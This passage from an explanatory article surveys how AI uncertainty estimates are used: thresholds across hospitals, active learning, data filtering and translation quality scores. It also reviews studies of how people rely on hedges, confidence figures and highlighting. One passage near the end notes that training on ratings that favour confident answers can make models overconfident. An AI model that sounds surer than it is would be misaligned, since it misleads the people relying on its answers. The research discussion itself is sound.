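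The staff's workload doesn't show the problem, so the second hospital also has to check some of the accepted answers. In a random sample of 200 accepted answers, it would expect to find about 16 errors instead of four. It could then choose a new threshold using its own records, but if confidence no longer separates right from wrong answers there, a stricter threshold will mostly add to the staff's work.

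Performance can drop sharply between hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis warning tool from the software company Epic on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool isn't a language model, but it also raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It gave alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

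### Choosing which examples to label

Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the work of building a model. In active learning, people label the examples that the current model is least sure about, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Suppose a clinic is training a classifier to find urgent messages from patients, and its staff have time to label two more. They would label the two messages that the current classifier is least sure about.

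| Message | Chance of being urgent, before | Label from staff | Chance of being urgent, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't breathe properly" | 0.97 | | 0.98 |
| "My chest feels tight on the stairs" | 0.52 | Urgent | 0.88 |
| "My chest hurts when I climb" | 0.41 | | 0.81 |
| "The new tablets make me dizzy" | 0.46 | Not urgent | 0.20 |
| "Can I move my appointment?" | 0.02 | | 0.02 |

The staff label the two messages closest to 0.5. The first label also corrects the classifier's prediction for the similar message about climbing. Labelling the message about the appointment would have changed the classifier very little.

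Choosing uncertain examples to label can greatly reduce the labeling needed when one class is rare. If one message in 500 is urgent, 1,000 randomly chosen messages will include about two urgent ones. In 1994, David Lewis and William Gale reported that choosing uncertain examples cut the number of labels needed to train a text classifier by as much as 500-fold.

Later results were less consistent. David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace found in 2019 that active learning didn't reliably beat choosing examples at random across language tasks and models. Examples chosen for one model also didn't consistently help a different model trained on them later. This matters in practice because people often keep using labelled data after replacing the model that selected them.

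In 2021, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues found one reason for such failures in systems that answer questions about images. Active learning kept choosing questions that the models were uncertain about but couldn't learn to answer even with more labels, such as those requiring outside knowledge. Removing many of these questions made active learning work much better.

Samplawski and colleagues' more recent tests of Bayesian methods, described earlier, were somewhat more encouraging. Whichever method the clinic uses to choose messages for labelling, it also needs a separate random sample of labelled messages. The chosen messages are unusually hard, so accuracy on them would be misleadingly low, and a temperature or threshold fitted to them would be wrong for ordinary messages.

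### Filtering training data

Filtering, by contrast, removes uncertain examples or gives them less weight. It is common with machine-generated data. In back-translation, for example, a model translates real German sentences into English, and developers use the pairs to train a system that translates from English into German. Some of the English translations are wrong.

A score that works well for selecting training data may be a poor guide to translation quality in other settings. Fomicheva and colleagues note that Wang and others (2019) used dropout to reduce the weight of bad back-translations, and that the variance over the dropout runs was among the best scores for this. In their own tests, the same variance had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.36 with human ratings, well below those of the average over the runs. A developer should therefore judge a filter by comparing the final model's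 performance with that of a model trained on a random selection of the same size.

Filtering can also easily remove useful data. If a filter drops 100 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 60 of those are correct translations of rare medical terms, it removes the most useful training examples along with 40 bad ones.

Active learning and filtering seem to require opposite treatment of difficult examples. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues partly reconciled them by tracking a model's confidence in each example's given label during training. Labels in which the model's confidence stayed low were often wrong, while examples on which its confidence kept changing tended to help it with unfamiliar data. The method requires labels, so it can clean an existing data set but can't choose what to label next.

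### Evidence from daily use

Translation offers the clearest evidence that organisations use such estimates daily. Memsource (2021), a maker of translation software, introduced a quality estimator in 2018 and reported that it was processing around 10 million text segments a month in more than 130 language pairs. Its customers could use the scores to decide whether to edit a machine translation or start again, to skip editing good translations, and to calculate translators' pay. Software companies have also published some machine translations without review, relying on quality estimates and limits on which texts qualify.

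These figures show that people use the scores, but not how many hours of editing the scores save or how many errors are missed. Most measurements of accuracy or effort come from test sets. These include the correlations with human ratings, the lower error rate on medical exam questions and the savings in labelling. The study closest to normal working conditions, by Sarti and colleagues, found no consistent time savings, although it tested highlighted words rather than the decision to skip editing.

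When a company skips the editor, it also loses the information it needs to check that decision. Memsource trained its estimator on machine translations and editors' corrections of them, and updated it every month. If high-scoring translations never reach an editor, the new training data contain no examples of the errors that the estimator missed. A company can avoid this by sending a small random sample of high-scoring translations to editors. If editors check 1,000 of these and change 30, about 3% of the unedited translations need correction, and the company can weigh that against the time it saves.

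## What people do with expressed uncertainty

When a person reads a model's answer before acting on it, an uncertainty estimate prevents errors only if it improves the person's decisions. To test this, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone and the two together, and count over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right ones).

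These measurements come from a study of 46 dermatology physicians by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could change their own. The table covers all 736 decisions, and its second and fourth figures are calculated from the published counts.

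| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70.8% |
| AI system alone | 87.5% |
| Physicians with the AI system | 82.6% |
| A perfect choice between the physician's answer and the system's | 94.0% |

The system helped the physicians, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the system was right. The physicians failed to switch to the right answer in 61 of these, an under-reliance rate of 36%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physicians abandoned their right answer in 17 of these, an over-reliance rate of 35%. Over-reliance is hard to see in the overall accuracy because the system was seldom wrong.

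Many studies do not ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's, and record only whether people agree with the model. These studies have to report agreement separately for right and wrong model answers, since more agreement is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbots show no confidence estimate, so readers judge an answer by its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers do this, using 301 participants and three models from OpenAI and Google. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and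 on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers adjusted their estimates to match the wording. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

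Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its confidence. They kept only the responses in which a participant had happened to see the matching wording, such as "not sure" when the model's probability was low. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning is therefore more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

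### Hedges in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 participants answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a search engine with a language model, four of them right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The table gives the participants' accuracy, as estimated by statistical models.

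| What participants saw | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with general hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges made participants significantly more accurate, while the smaller gain from general hedges could be due to chance. Both groups did worse than people who had no AI, but the system was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

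The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. Their benefit came from making people more cautious in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong but can do harm when most are right. The group with general hedges illustrates this. On answers the AI got right, a hedge lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. On answers it got wrong, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. At these rates, hedging an answer pays only if its chance of being wrong is above

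$$\frac{94.8-83.1}{(94.8-83.1)+(48.0-32.8)} \approx 43\%$$

If only 10% of a system's answers were wrong, randomly placed hedges would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about 9 percentage points. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, so the exact threshold means little. But they show why a good system should hedge only its most doubtful answers, which requires an uncertainty estimate that ranks answers well.

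### What "likely" means

Hedging words have no fixed numerical meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" in its reports as a probability of at least 90%. A 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues found that lay readers in 24 countries took the panel's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range after the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions.

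The variation arises partly because readers combine a word with what they already believe about the subject. "A slight chance of snow" suggests a higher probability in December than in October. Readers also differ in how they use the words. Suppose a model writes "probably" before answers that are right 70% of the time, and errors are serious enough that an answer is worth accepting only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 60% will correctly look for more evidence, while one who takes it to mean 90% will wrongly accept the answer.

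A model's hedges can therefore be consistent and still mislead. Neil Band and colleagues address this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) by testing the reader's forecasts instead of the model's words. Suppose a reader *f* uses a text *z* to answer a related question *x*, and gives each possible answer *a* a probability. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if, for every probability *p*,

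$$P\bigl(a \text{ is correct} \mid f(a \mid x, z) = p\bigr) = p$$

So if the reader of a biography gives a 70% probability to each of many claims about birthplaces, 70% of them should be right.

The model first learns from examples to write long texts with statements of confidence, such as "I estimate a 30% chance of…". It is then trained with reinforcement learning. Another language model reads the text and makes forecasts from it, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the correct answer. Suppose there are two possible birthplaces, and the one the model favours has a 70% chance of being right. A text that leads the reader to forecast 70% for that birthplace gets an average reward of −0.61. One that sounds certain and leads to a forecast of 99% gets −1.39, and one so vague that the reader forecasts 50% gets −0.69. The reward therefore discourages both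 overconfidence and needless vagueness.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way. In tests with simulated and human readers, it was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The method depends on how closely the language model that simulates the reader during training resembles real readers. If a patient interprets "probably" differently from that model, the patient's forecasts can be badly calibrated even though the training succeeded.

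### Numbers, labels and highlighting

Readers can disagree about what a confidence figure measures, even though numbers avoid the vagueness of words. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confident". Some took the figure to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview.

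The same researchers then showed 5,151 people one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some participants saw a percentage, a label ("high" or "low" confidence), cautious or confident wording with source icons, or source icons alone. High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, but the study measured people's impressions, not whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so it doesn't show that labels are better.

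Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured decisions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Participant's answer right | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
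|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting made them agree with the AI more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. The diagram of reasoning steps made people less sure of their own answers, yet they opened a linked source for only 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, perhaps because the diagram itself seemed like a check.

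The highlighting was based on token probabilities and the other two displays on the model's stated confidence, so the results don't isolate the effect of format. Token probabilities are a questionable basis for highlighting because they also reflect the choice of wording. With 48 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Highlighting uncertain words also had little effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate how many beans were in a jar, before and after advice from GPT-4o. It changed reliance less than the two alternatives, a standing disclaimer and advice that gave hints instead of the answer. For the most part, the alternatives reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The hints made people better at keeping their own right answers,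 but took much longer to work through.

Highlighting uncertain passages may lead readers to assume that someone has checked the rest of the text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of an answer, warns of this risk. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats in every sample, because estimates based on agreement between samples don't mark them.

### Objections to showing uncertainty

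Many chatbots warn under every answer that AI can make mistakes, and critics argue that people stop reading the notice. Bo and colleagues' results suggest that such notices can sometimes help. The disclaimer was the only one of their three measures that improved the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance, though only on the logic questions. Each person answered four questions, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of use. More specific warnings may have a stronger effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read detailed messages about the risks were generally less comfortable relying on chatbots instead of ordinary search than people who saw the generic notice, most clearly for medical questions. But a warning that is the same for every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, so it can't help readers choose which answers to check.

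Another objection is commercial, that users prefer systems that sound sure, and some evidence supports it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that users were more satisfied when the AI seemed confident, and that they may prefer a less reliable answer to a refusal. If people also favor confident answers when they rate outputs for training, training on those ratings can make later models more overconfident.

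But the preference depends on the wording and on what users later learn. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, general hedges didn't lower participants' willingness to use the system. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than overconfident ones. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust fell further after a confident error than after one marked as doubtful. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness mattered far more to them than the display of uncertainty. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to show honest doubt in areas such as programming, where users discover mistakes, and less reason where users rarely discover them.

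The hardest objection to answer is that even a calibrated confidence can be misleading in a single case. Calibration, like the coverage of a prediction set, holds only on average, so a confidence of 80% can be far too high for a patient with a rare condition. A more fine-grained estimate would reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

The best response to a stated level of confidence is to use it to decide which answers to check. People can do this. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Sources then give readers evidence about the particular case, but readers may abandon a correct answer if they think a source supports a wrong one. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians were right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of the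 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.
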